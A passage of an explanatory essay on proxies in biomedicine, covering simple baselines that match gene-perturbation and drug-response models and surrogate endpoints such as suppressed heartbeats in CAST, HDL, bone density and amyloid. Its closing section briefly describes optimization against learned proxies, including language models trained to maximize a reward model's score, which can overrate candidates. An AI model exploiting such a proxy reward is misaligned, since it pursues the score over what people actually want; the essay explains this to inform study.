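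prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result for untreated cells.

If another gene's activity is 2.0 in untreated cells, 2.5 after a change to A and 2.3 after a change to B, the rule predicts 2.8 after both changes. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule. By design, the rule can't find interactions, where changing two genes together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. But none of the models was better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

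The second test used single genes that were absent from the training data. The simplest rule for this test was to predict the average result of all the training experiments, whichever gene the experimenters had switched off. None of the deep learning models that could attempt this task consistently beat that rule. In the pairs test, three of the foundation models gave nearly the same prediction for most genes regardless of which pair had been changed.

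The best approach was a simple linear model that had learned about the genes from similar experiments in a different cell line. Training on large atlases of undisturbed cells helped only a little. This fits the example of the pump and the alarm, where a few presses of a button were more useful than a million log entries. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, but note that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

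*Systema*, a framework for evaluating such models, also found that simple averages performed comparably to established methods across ten datasets. Averages do well because many different changes to a cell set off some of the same responses. A poorly chosen measure can hide how little a model improves on these averages. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) reports that every model's predictions correlated at about 0.98 to 0.99 with measured activity across all genes, because most genes barely change. The correlations with the changes themselves were modest.

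Results from autumn 2026 are somewhat better for the models. In *AmbiModBench* (2026), a fairly simple statistical method beat the training average by 2.31 percentage points in one cell line, and its advantage grew with more training data. It had no advantage in a second cell line, and a third dataset was inconclusive. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, including the training average, on genes held out from six datasets. The best overall was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that used a public database of gene functions. Models can therefore predict something specific about untested genes, at least in some cells, and existing biological knowledge seems to help more than a complex design.

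Panagopoulos and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers score these models. Many models predict one average profile per gene, and the scoring software copies that profile many times to match the number of real cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, the test statistic is about 7.6 times too large, so tiny predicted effects look significant. On the measure most affected, the best-ranked method changed in 86.7% of comparisons when the researchers scored longer lists of genes.

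*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures but considers the question still open. Valence Labs, a developer of such models, claims in *Grounding Perturbation Prediction in Biological Knowledge* that for single genes its TxPert model comes close to the reproducibility of the experiments themselves. In *Virtual Cell @ ICLR*, the company concedes that simple baselines are still stronger in most settings. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, now under way, is a harder test in which competitors predict responses in cell types the models have never seen. Biologists need these predictions most, because many such cells are difficult or impossible to experiment on directly.

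### A high correlation that ignores the tumor

Cancer researchers test drugs on cell lines grown from tumors and record the concentration of drug needed to suppress the cells. A model predicts the logarithm of that concentration from information about the drug and the cell line. Developers often report a single correlation across all pairs of drugs and cell lines. For drugs absent from the training data, that correlation has stayed around 0.45 to 0.55 for years.

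In the single-author preprint *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction*, Heo (2026) compared such models with a rule that predicts each drug's true average and ignores the cell line. The rule's correlation was 0.837. It couldn't be used for a new drug, whose average is unknown, but it shows what the overall correlation measures. For a rule of this kind, the squared correlation equals the share of the variation that lies between drugs, so about 70% of the variation (0.837²) comes from some drugs working at far lower concentrations than others. A doctor couldn't use the rule to work out which patients will respond to a drug, because it gives the same number for every patient.

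Heo therefore calculated the correlation across cell lines separately for each drug and averaged the results. A model with no information about the drug scored 0.645, because some cell lines are fragile and respond to most drugs. Adding the drug's chemical structure, its known protein targets or its effects on gene activity raised the score by no more than 0.001. Adding random numbers instead of the chemical structure raised it by the same amount. The model could rank tumors by their general fragility, but it had learned almost nothing about which drugs work on which tumors.

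Changing the training data helped more than describing the drugs better. For drugs that block EGFR, a protein that drives some cancers, the correlation was 0.425 after training on all drugs and 0.799 after training only on other EGFR drugs. Heo explains that a model trained on every kind of drug learns how fragile cells are in general, which masks the weaker signals specific to one mechanism. However, there were only seven EGFR drugs, and drugs that act on programmed cell death showed no such improvement. Another approach was to test the new drug on 50 cell lines and find known drugs with similar results, which raised the average correlation from 0.645 to 0.701. Repeated experiments on the same drugs correlate at only about 0.754, so there is little room for further improvement.

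These scores are for cell lines that also appear in the training data. When Heo held out whole cell lines, the model could not rank them well, even for drugs it had been trained on. This seriously limits its use in medicine, because each new patient's tumor is also absent from the training data.

### Baselines that leave out an input

A developer can turn Heo's comparison into a routine check. The first part is to decide which input the model is supposed to use, build a baseline that ignores it, and score the model and the baseline in the same way. If the baseline does as well as the model, the test gives no evidence that the model uses the input, though it may still do so.

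The second part is to hold out whole groups instead of random records. Heo's data cover 233 drugs and 687 cell lines. If a developer holds out a random fifth of the pairs, about 550 results for each drug remain in the training data, enough to learn its average potency almost exactly. A model could then score above 0.8 without learning anything about tumors. Holding out whole drugs prevents this. Which groups to hold out depends on what will be new when people use the model:

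| What users want to predict | Baseline that ignores the input of interest | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Which tumors respond to a new drug | Each tumor's average response to other drugs | Whole drugs |
| Which known drug suits a new patient | Each drug's average effect | Whole patients or cell lines |
| The effect of switching off an untested gene | The average effect of the tested genes | Whole genes |
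| The same gene's effect in an untested cell type | Its average effect in the tested cell types | Whole cell types |
| How strongly a molecule binds to a new protein | A prediction from the molecule alone | Whole protein families |

In the doctoral thesis *Towards addressing structural data limitations in machine learning*, Durant (2025) used a similar check on models that predict binding strength from the structure of a protein and its ligand. Baselines whose inputs obscured the physics of binding matched or beat the advanced models. Durant concluded that better training data would probably improve predictions more than a better algorithm.

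The check works only if the developer doesn't use the test data until the end. Heo found that two shortcuts by the developers had inflated one published correlation of 0.745. Choosing the version of the model that did best on the test data added about 0.04, and reporting the best of ten test groups instead of the average added 0.20.

### Ten million conditions

It is possible to estimate roughly how much of human cell biology experimenters have covered. The Deep Phenotype companion to Koller's essay starts from about 19,400 protein-coding genes. One atlas of human tissue distinguishes 475 types of cell. Switching off each gene in each type would take

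19,400 × 475 ≈ 9.2 million experiments,

or about 10 million, without repeating any of them or varying the dose, the timing or the state of disease. There are about 188 million possible pairs of genes, so testing every pair in every cell type would take about 90 billion. Against this, the companion counts about 10,000 distinct changes that experimenters have measured, in fewer than a hundred kinds of cell, nearly all of them laboratory cell lines. It puts the shortfall for single genes at about a thousandfold.

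The two figures in that estimate aren't comparable, because the 10 million includes each gene once for every cell type and the 10,000 includes it only once. If experimenters had made all 10,000 changes in 100 kinds of cell, they would have covered a million combinations, a tenth of the total. The real figure is lower, but the largest screen in the companion covers the whole genome in sixteen cellular contexts, which is about 310,000 combinations, or one in thirty. According to the companion, its argument would survive a hundredfold error in any of its figures, but it would not survive one for single genes counted this way. The gap is much wider for anyone who needs results from ordinary human tissue, because the sixteen contexts are cell lines and stem cells.

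A model does not need an example of every condition. If the effects of two genes usually add up, experiments on 19,400 single genes are enough to predict most results for the 188 million pairs. In the data that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used, about 4% of the measurements on pairs (5,035 of 124,000) differed detectably from the sum of the two single-gene effects. How much data a model needs therefore depends on how regular the biology is, and on whether users care about the regular cases or the exceptions.

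Protein folding is very regular, which is why AlphaFold's developers could pool structures from every species. Naef and Bronstein suggest that the Protein Data Bank already covered most of the folds that occur in nature. When researchers applied AlphaFold 2 to known protein sequences on a large scale, it predicted only one new fold. They acknowledge that this could also mean the model is poor at predicting new folds. The archive took five decades of work and cost up to $50 billion by one estimate. (Their own interest is in new kinds of data for machine learning, which Naef's company produces.)

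Alzheimer's researchers can't pool their data in the same way. Mice and humans share about 85% of their protein-coding genes, but the immune and blood vessel genes differ more than most, and human genetic studies link these genes to the disease. Amyloid-β, the protein that builds up in patients' brains, differs between humans and rodents at three positions, and rodents don't normally develop the deposits. Researchers have bred more than 100 genetically altered mouse strains to imitate the disease. According to Deep Phenotype, the two most widely used strains reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes seen in patients, or about 42% with further alterations. More mouse data would describe the mouse disease more precisely, but scientists have to study the rest of the human disease in human tissue, which is scarce and expensive.

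### Can more capable AI make up for missing data?

Some AI developers expect fast progress in medicine despite such gaps. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI will greatly increase both the number and the quality of new drugs. He predicts many treatments that "work really well out of the blue" and wants regulators to be ready to approve them faster. An August 2026 article in Transformer, by a writer who trained as a neuroscientist, quotes the essay and disputes this optimism. The article also presents a broader version of the optimists' case, which it attributes to an imagined enthusiast, not to Amodei. On this view, superintelligent systems with robot laboratories would design better experiments, need fewer measurements, simulate measurements nobody could make and find overlooked patterns in old data.

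The author replies that "that which has not been measured cannot become training data." AlphaFold learned from protein structures measured over decades, and no such archive exists for cancer. Measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so nobody can watch the same tumor cells evolve. Much of the old data is disorganized, and important details were never recorded. Weather forecasters can fill gaps with equations for the atmosphere, but biologists have no comparable equations for the body. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that works on aging, adds that no one can speed up measuring how long a primate lives.

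Much of this is compatible with the enthusiast's case. A capable system might well choose better experiments. In the example of the drug's dose and timing, it would find that the existing records can't distinguish between the formulas and propose testing 4 milligrams over 1 hour. The laboratory would avoid a thousand useless experiments but would still have to run that one. Both sides can also agree that old data contain overlooked information, as the knee X-rays did, and that no analysis will recover information that nobody recorded.

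They do disagree about simulation. Unmeasured outcomes can sometimes be predicted, even though the reply is right about labels. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes that no one has measured, and the Basel group's simulations gave answers for altered proteins without a laboratory experiment. AlphaFold had examples that covered most folds, and the simulations relied on a good account of the forces between atoms. To simulate a disease in a whole patient, an AI system would need similarly broad examples or a similarly good account of the underlying processes, or would have to piece together enough from scattered biological knowledge. The random forest that used a database of gene functions is a small success of that last kind. Nothing comparable yet exists for the course of a disease, so the enthusiast's claim is a forecast. More capable systems could prove it right, but we would only know by comparing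 their predictions with what happens to patients.

The other real disagreement is about time. In Deep Phenotype's model, drug development takes 108 months from choosing a candidate to launch, and patients spend 54 of those months under treatment and observation. If AI cut everything else to zero, a drug would still take four and a half years. The companion estimates that AI can realistically remove 12 to 18 months, or 11–17% of the total. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, makes the related point in Transformer that better odds of a drug working don't shorten the time it takes to prove that it works.

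Amodei's prediction of better drugs could still come true even if trials stay as slow as they are today, because fewer trials would fail. Better drugs would also make trials somewhat easier, since detecting an effect twice as large takes roughly a quarter as many patients, and recruiting them takes less time. But a trial that measures remission after five years will last at least five years, however large the effect. Amodei and Teslo would both like trials to use earlier measurements, such as a change in the blood, instead of survival. AI might help find such measurements, but it would have to learn from trials that had followed patients long enough to measure survival.

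## Testing whether a change in the proxy changes the outcome

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a blood value or the size of a tumor, that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of an outcome such as symptoms or death. These trials can be shorter, because blood values change long before patients die, and smaller, because every patient has a blood value to measure but few have a heart attack during the trial. Their results are useful only if drugs that improve the measurement also improve the outcome. Researchers have tested this for several drugs by measuring both in large randomized trials, and some improved the measurement but increased deaths.

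### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system. Afterwards the heart sometimes contracts before it has filled with blood, which doctors record as an extra beat. According to the philosophical article *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, doctors wanted to suppress these beats because they make the heart pump less blood and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is usually fatal within minutes. Heart attack survivors with extra beats are also more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats well. According to DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, doctors prescribed drugs of this class for this purpose to hundreds of thousands of patients a year, although regulators had not approved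 that use.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry record, shows that 27 centers began enrolling in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400 patients. All had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, but few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide and moricizine on each patient to find one that worked. By March 1989, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. The investigators randomly assigned those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo. A drug had therefore already improved the proxy in every patient being compared, which should have given the drugs their best chance.

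On April 11, 1989, the trial's safety board reviewed the results and, according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, was surprised by them. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped giving them. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives slightly higher totals, which break down as follows:

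| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Noncardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

Over an average of ten months, 8.3% of the treated patients and 3.5% of the others died, or one additional death for about every 21 patients treated. Most of the additional deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, and the investigators could not explain why. Nonfatal heart attacks, heart failure and fainting were about equally common in both groups.

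The trial continued with moricizine and a new design. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators enrolled patients with weaker hearts and more recent heart attacks, and added a placebo group to the phase in which doctors tried out the drug. Without that group, nobody could have told whether the drug had caused a death in this phase. In the first two weeks, more patients died of cardiac causes on moricizine than on placebo, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial too, in August 1991.

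These results apply to people who have had a heart attack, and evidence of harm, like evidence of benefit, may not hold for other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended the warning about flecainide to many heart conditions that CAST never studied.

### Better cholesterol and denser bones

Heart attacks are less common in people with more HDL cholesterol and more common in people with more LDL cholesterol. Statins lower LDL, but NEJM Journal Watch notes that patients on statins who have low HDL are still at higher risk, so raising HDL ought to help them. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (2007), Barter, Caulfield and colleagues gave 15,067 patients a statin and randomly assigned half to take torcetrapib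 as well. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in the torcetrapib group.

The trial was planned to last four and a half years but ended after a median of 550 days. American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that 6.2% of the torcetrapib group had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0% of the other patients, and that 1.2% died, compared with 0.8%. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, which seemed a likely cause, but deaths were less common among patients whose blood pressure rose more (0.9%) than among those whose pressure rose little or not at all (1.5%). The drug also increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and this increase was another possible cause. Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking the protein was itself harmful.

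Fluoride similarly raised bone density without reducing fractures in women with osteoporosis, who have low bone density and break bones easily. In *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues describe a four-year trial in which 202 women took calcium with either 75 milligrams of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo. Fluoride increased bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% at the top of the thighbone. But the women who took it had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group (a difference that could be due to chance), and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24.

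*Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000), a review of several trials, also found that fluoride made spines denser without reducing spinal fractures, and that there were more fractures elsewhere at higher doses. One trial that gave slow-release fluoride at intervals did find fewer spinal fractures, so the dose and form may matter. The usual explanation, given in the Institute for Progress' *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, is that fluoride replaces part of the mineral in bone and makes it denser but more brittle.

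### How a proxy can cause health and still mislead

Suppose a treatment raises a proxy by 2 units and each unit of the proxy adds 1 point to a patient's health. The treatment also takes away 3 points through a separate path that doesn't involve the proxy. The net effect on health is

2 × 1 − 3 = −1.

A treatment can improve a proxy, and the proxy can improve health, yet the treatment can still make patients worse. This can happen even when patients with a higher proxy are healthier in both the treated and untreated groups. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines it in terms of average causal effects and points out that knowing that the proxy improves the outcome isn't enough to rule out the paradox.

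If a treatment changes the proxy by a, each unit of proxy changes health by b, and the treatment also changes health by c through a path separate from the proxy, the net effect on health is ab + c. A trial with a surrogate endpoint measures only a. Earlier research may provide b, but c is specific to each drug, and researchers can learn it only by tracking the health of patients who take that drug.

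Confounding can also produce the same result. Badly damaged hearts may produce more extra beats and also be more likely to stop. If so, extra beats would predict death, but suppressing them would not repair the damage. In the example, b would be zero and treated patients would lose the full 3 points. Records of untreated patients may look the same whether the beats cause deaths or only accompany them, just as the hospital's log did for the pump and the alarm.

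The paradox can even occur without confounding or a separate path, if the treatment changes the proxy in some people and the proxy matters in others. Suppose that in half of all patients the treatment raises the proxy by 5, but the proxy has no effect on their health. In the other half it lowers the proxy by 1, and each unit is worth 2 points of health. The averages are then the same as before:

- average effect of the treatment on the proxy: (5 − 1)/2 = 2
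- average effect of one unit of proxy on health: (0 + 2)/2 = 1
- average effect of the treatment on health: (0 − 2)/2 = −1

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes a checklist by VanderWeele that covers these three routes: whether the treatment might harm the outcome directly, whether confounding might explain the association, and whether the treatment might affect the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate matters. A developer who can answer "probably not" to all three has more reason to trust the surrogate. But these answers are judgments, and many cardiologists would presumably have answered "probably not" before CAST.

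*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists one set of conditions, from Parast and colleagues, that rules out the paradox. Patients with higher surrogate values must do at least as well as those with lower values. For any cutoff, the share of patients with surrogate values above it must be at least as large among treated patients as among untreated ones. Treated patients must also do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The example with the separate path violates this third condition, because treated patients do 3 points worse at the same value. A developer can't check the third condition for a new drug without following patients who take it until the outcome, and the surrogate was supposed to make that follow-up unnecessary.

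A drug that helps patients on average can still harm some of them in ways the surrogate doesn't reveal. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes the extreme case, in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate value worsens nobody's outcome, but the treatment still harms some patients.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. Among patients with the same surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received must not help predict the outcome. This last requirement means that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. DeMets and colleagues quote an older warning that "a correlate does not a surrogate make," and they consider capturing the whole effect essential.

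The criteria are hard to satisfy. They require a trial that measured the real outcome and found an effect, so a developer can't use them to avoid running that trial for the same drug. The last criterion also requires evidence that a difference is absent, which takes far more data than showing that one exists. Suppose a drug improves health by 1 point overall. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the estimated difference between treated and untreated is 0, with a margin of error of 1 point either way, so the surrogate may capture all of the drug's effect or none of it.

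Comparing patients with the same surrogate value can also undo the benefit of randomization. If a drug raises everyone's surrogate value by 2, a treated patient with a value of 5 would have had 3 without the drug, while an untreated patient with a value of 5 has it naturally. If people with naturally low values are frailer for other reasons, the treated patients will seem to do worse even if the drug causes no harm by another route. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that adjusting for the surrogate is not the same as setting it by experiment, and that data can meet Prentice's criteria without any causal link between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome.

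*Informed decision‐making* reviews a method that Frangakis and Rubin proposed to avoid this problem. They group patients by the surrogate values they would have both with and without treatment, and compare outcomes only within each group. This keeps the comparison fair, but each patient is either treated or not, so researchers see only one of the two values and have to infer which group the patient belongs to.

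### Using whole trials as data points

Most researchers now validate surrogates by comparing many trials. They calculate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome in each trial, then fit a line across the trials that predicts the second effect from the first. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls this trial-level surrogacy, to distinguish it from a surrogate's ability to predict which patients will do well.

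The difference matters a great deal in cancer research. Suppose that, whatever drug they take, the 40% of patients with slow-growing tumors live 24 months and the 60% with fast-growing tumors live 12. Drug A shrinks tumors in half of the slow-growing group, drug B shrinks them in the whole group, and neither shrinks fast-growing tumors. With either drug, patients whose tumors shrink live longer on average than those whose tumors don't. Drug B doubles the share of patients whose tumors shrink, from 20% to 40%. But average survival is 16.8 months with both drugs.

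Real data show a weaker version of this. DeMets and colleagues discuss Ritchie and colleagues' review of 24 randomized Phase II trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. The correlation between a drug's effect on tumor shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). For progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, it was 0.42 (0.04 to 0.81). DeMets and colleagues think short-term tumor measurements miss much of the drugs' later effect, so these surrogates may also make a useful drug look ineffective.

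Bone density has passed a stricter test. Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, used data on 122,235 people from 22 placebo-controlled trials of osteoporosis drugs. For each trial, they calculated how much the drug changed hip bone density compared with the placebo, and how much it reduced fractures. They then fitted a line across the trials, giving more weight to those with more precise estimates of the effect on fractures. The table shows r², the share of the variation in fracture results across trials that the density results explain. The last column gives the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on density that would predict fewer fractures with reasonable confidence.

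| Type of fracture | r², density after 12 months | r², density after 24 months | Surrogate threshold effect at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine, seen on X-rays | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.43% |
| Hip | 0.27 | 0.41 | 3.07% |
| Anywhere but the spine | 0.27 | 0.53 | 2.13% |
| All clinical fractures | 0.46 | 0.71 | 2.04% |

Suppose the line predicts that the logarithm of the relative fracture risk falls by 0.10 for each 1% of added density, and the result of a new trial should lie within 0.20 of the line 95% of the time. If a drug adds d percent, the upper limit of the prediction is −0.10 × d + 0.20. This limit reaches zero, meaning no effect on fractures, at d = 2, so the threshold is a 2% gain in density. A drug that adds 3% has a predicted relative risk of 0.74, with limits of 0.61 and 0.90, so it will almost certainly prevent fractures. A drug that adds 1% has a predicted relative risk of 0.90,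 with limits of 0.74 and 1.11, so it might do nothing or cause some harm. The threshold accounts for how loosely the trials fit the line, which a correlation alone doesn't show.

The results are weakest for hip fractures, the most dangerous kind. About a quarter of patients die within a year, according to the Institute for Progress. The estimates are also uncertain because each trial is only one data point. For spinal fractures, the 95% confidence interval for the 24-month r² runs from 0.33 to 0.84, which includes values below 0.65, the minimum some researchers set for an acceptable surrogate.

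In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the change in hip density after 24 months as a validated surrogate, but only in Phase III trials of drugs for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture (FDA, 2025). The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors wider use of good surrogates, estimates that trials could shrink from 10,000 or more participants to between 500 and 1,000 and take less than 18 months. The estimated duration seems optimistic, given that the FDA requires a measurement at 24 months.

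The validation took a small group of academics 12 years and about $2 million, even though other researchers had already run all the trials. They spent most of those years getting the data from companies. A single fracture trial can cost over $500 million, but no company had much reason to pay for a surrogate that its competitors could use too.

Smaller trials are more likely to miss side effects, which the regression doesn't measure. Merck tested the drug odanacatib in more than 16,000 women, and the regression predicted its effect on spinal fractures almost exactly. The company abandoned the drug because it increased the risk of stroke. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients who have a stroke from 1% to 1.4%. With 8,000 patients in each group, researchers would expect 80 strokes on placebo and 112 on the drug, which is a clear warning. With 500 in each group, they would expect 5 and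 7, a difference too small to notice.

### Where surrogates work

HIV viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood, is one of medicine's most successful surrogates, and regulators have relied on it to approve HIV drugs since the late 1990s. The virus causes the disease, so a drug that suppresses it acts on the main path to illness and death. Trials of several kinds of drugs supported this link. The drugs' side effects are small compared with the harm of untreated AIDS. In the formula, ab is large and c is small.

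The CD4 count, an earlier HIV surrogate, was less reliable. It measures the immune cells that HIV destroys, and it predicts which patients will become ill. In the Concorde trial, people without symptoms who started the drug zidovudine at once had higher CD4 counts than people who waited, but after three years they were no more likely to be alive. *Surrogate end points and their role in clinical trial* (2009), a letter to a medical journal, cites Concorde as a reason to doubt the CD4 count as a surrogate.

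DeMets and colleagues give blood pressure as another valid surrogate, for drugs that lower it, and the return of colon cancer after surgery as a valid surrogate for a particular family of chemotherapy drugs. Researchers validated both using completed trials that had measured the outcomes patients care about. DeMets and colleagues argue that a surrogate needs this evidence as well as a good understanding of how the disease and the drug work, because that understanding is never complete.

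### Why a new kind of drug needs new evidence

A trial-level regression estimates what usually happens with the drugs in the trials, including their typical side effects. A new drug may reach the same surrogate value through a different mechanism and have a different c. The clearest example is fluoride, which none of the 22 bone trials tested. It raised bone density at the top of the thighbone by far more than any threshold in the table. (The scans covered slightly different parts of the hip, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.) The regression line would have predicted far fewer fractures with fluoride.

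Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density*, checked whether the relationship between changes in bone density and fractures depends on how a drug works. Most osteoporosis drugs slow the breakdown of bone, while others stimulate new growth. For spinal fractures after 24 months, r² was 0.78 for the drugs that slow breakdown and 0.73 for all drugs together. The similarity is limited evidence that the relationship holds for both types, because 12 of the 14 trials in the full analysis were also in the restricted one. Three further trials, in which patients took a growth-stimulating drug followed by one that slows breakdown, provide better evidence. All three exceeded the thresholds and found fewer fractures. The researchers say they had too few trials of growth-stimulating drugs to analyze them separately.

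The Institute for Progress calls fluoride exceptional because it changes the chemistry of bone directly, while nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act through the cells that build and remove bone. It adds that regulators now require animal evidence that density and strength increase together, which would have stopped fluoride before it reached patients. These are good reasons to trust bone density for drugs that work through those cells, but they don't rule out an unexpected effect on another organ.

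The same limit applies to cholesterol. Lowering LDL with statins prevents heart attacks, but torcetrapib also lowered LDL, and heart attacks and other cardiovascular events went up. DeMets and colleagues warn that a proxy that is valid for one drug may not be valid even for another in the same class, and that evidence about tumor shrinkage from chemotherapy doesn't apply to checkpoint inhibitors.

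### Approving cancer drugs early

Regulators often accept surrogates that nobody has validated. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* reports that a surrogate was the primary endpoint in 49% of the main trials behind new drug uses that the FDA approved between 2002 and 2012. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, a drug for a serious disease can go on sale if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit in further trials.

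*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Scheffer Cliff, 2024) followed up 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 of them (43%) had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. The FDA had given full approval to 29, and 10 had been withdrawn. Some drugs therefore received full approval without showing either benefit, usually because they had improved another surrogate such as progression-free survival. A drug that has not shown a survival benefit may still have one, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which narrows the difference in survival between the groups.

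The drug melphalan flufenamide improved a proxy but was not shown to improve survival. The FDA approved it in 2021 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, because about a quarter of patients responded to it. In the confirmatory trial, it delayed the cancer's growth longer than the comparison drug did, but more patients taking it died (the hazard ratio for death was 1.10, which could be due to chance). The FDA withdrew its approval in February 2024.

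The case for early approval is that people with advanced cancer can't wait years for a survival trial. Imatinib, which turned a fatal leukemia into a manageable disease for most patients, reached the market this way in 2001. Whether the policy helps on balance depends on how much the successful drugs help patients and how much the others harm them. Suppose 43% of early-approved drugs add six months of life and the other 57% take away two. The average patient then gains 0.43 × 6 − 0.57 × 2 = 1.4 months. If the unsuccessful drugs take away five months, the average patient loses 0.3 months. Surrogates provide little information about that harm, so it matters how quickly the confirmatory trials produce results. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that such a trial be under way before it approves a drug.

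In April 2024, the FDA's cancer advisers voted 12 to 0 to accept a new surrogate for accelerated approval of myeloma drugs. The surrogate is a sensitive test for the few cancer cells that remain after treatment. It predicts well which patients will do better, but there was weaker evidence across trials that treatments that improve the test result also improve outcomes. The vote covered only accelerated approval, and companies still have to follow patients for longer. DeMets and colleagues would require the main trial of any drug to measure how patients feel, function or survive unless the surrogate has been properly validated.

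### Removing amyloid in Alzheimer's disease

The FDA applied the same policy to Alzheimer's disease in June 2021, when it approved the antibody aducanumab because it removes amyloid plaques from patients' brains. One of the drug's two large trials had found slightly slower decline at a high dose, but the other had not. The agency's outside advisers had opposed approval. In January 2024, the manufacturer announced that it would stop selling the drug.

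Two later antibodies did better on the outcome. In lecanemab's main trial, 1,795 people with early disease took the drug or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, they declined by 1.21 points with the drug and 1.66 with the placebo. Donanemab, which the FDA approved in July 2024, reduced the decline by about 0.7 points on the same scale. Gantenerumab also removed a large amount of plaque, but in two trials with nearly 1,000 patients each, it reduced the decline by 0.31 and 0.19 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Plaque removal therefore seems to be associated with a modest benefit, but there are too few trials to estimate a reliable threshold like the one for bone density.

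The evidence also doesn't extend to every way of lowering amyloid. Verubecestat, a pill that blocks amyloid production, reduced amyloid in patients' spinal fluid by more than 60% but did not slow their decline. In one trial, patients on a high dose got slightly worse. The drug may have been given too late in the disease or harmed the brain in some other way, but a model that scored drugs only by how much they lower amyloid in spinal fluid would have rated it highly.

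Supporters of the antibodies argue that slowing the decline by about a quarter is worthwhile in a disease with few treatments, and that the benefit may grow over time. Critics doubt that patients or their families would notice a difference of 0.45 points, and an 18-month trial can't show whether that difference later grows. The antibodies can also cause swelling in the brain, which scans found in about 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% on donanemab. The swelling usually causes no symptoms, but a few patients have died. The European Medicines Agency recommended against lecanemab in July 2024 because of this risk. In November the agency recommended approval for a narrower group that excludes people with two copies of a gene variant that makes the swelling more likely.

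## Optimizing against a learned proxy

Drug developers test a few candidates at a time, and they choose them for several reasons besides their effect on a surrogate. A computer program that searches for the highest score uses only the score and can try far more candidates than any laboratory, so it is much more likely to find candidates that the proxy overrates. Developers of language models face this problem routinely, because they train one model to predict which answers people prefer and then train another to produce answers that the first model scores highly.

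### Features that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when a proxy is incomplete. In its model, the world has several features, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, increasing one feature means reducing another. A designer gives a machine a proxy that counts only some of the features, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy's value.

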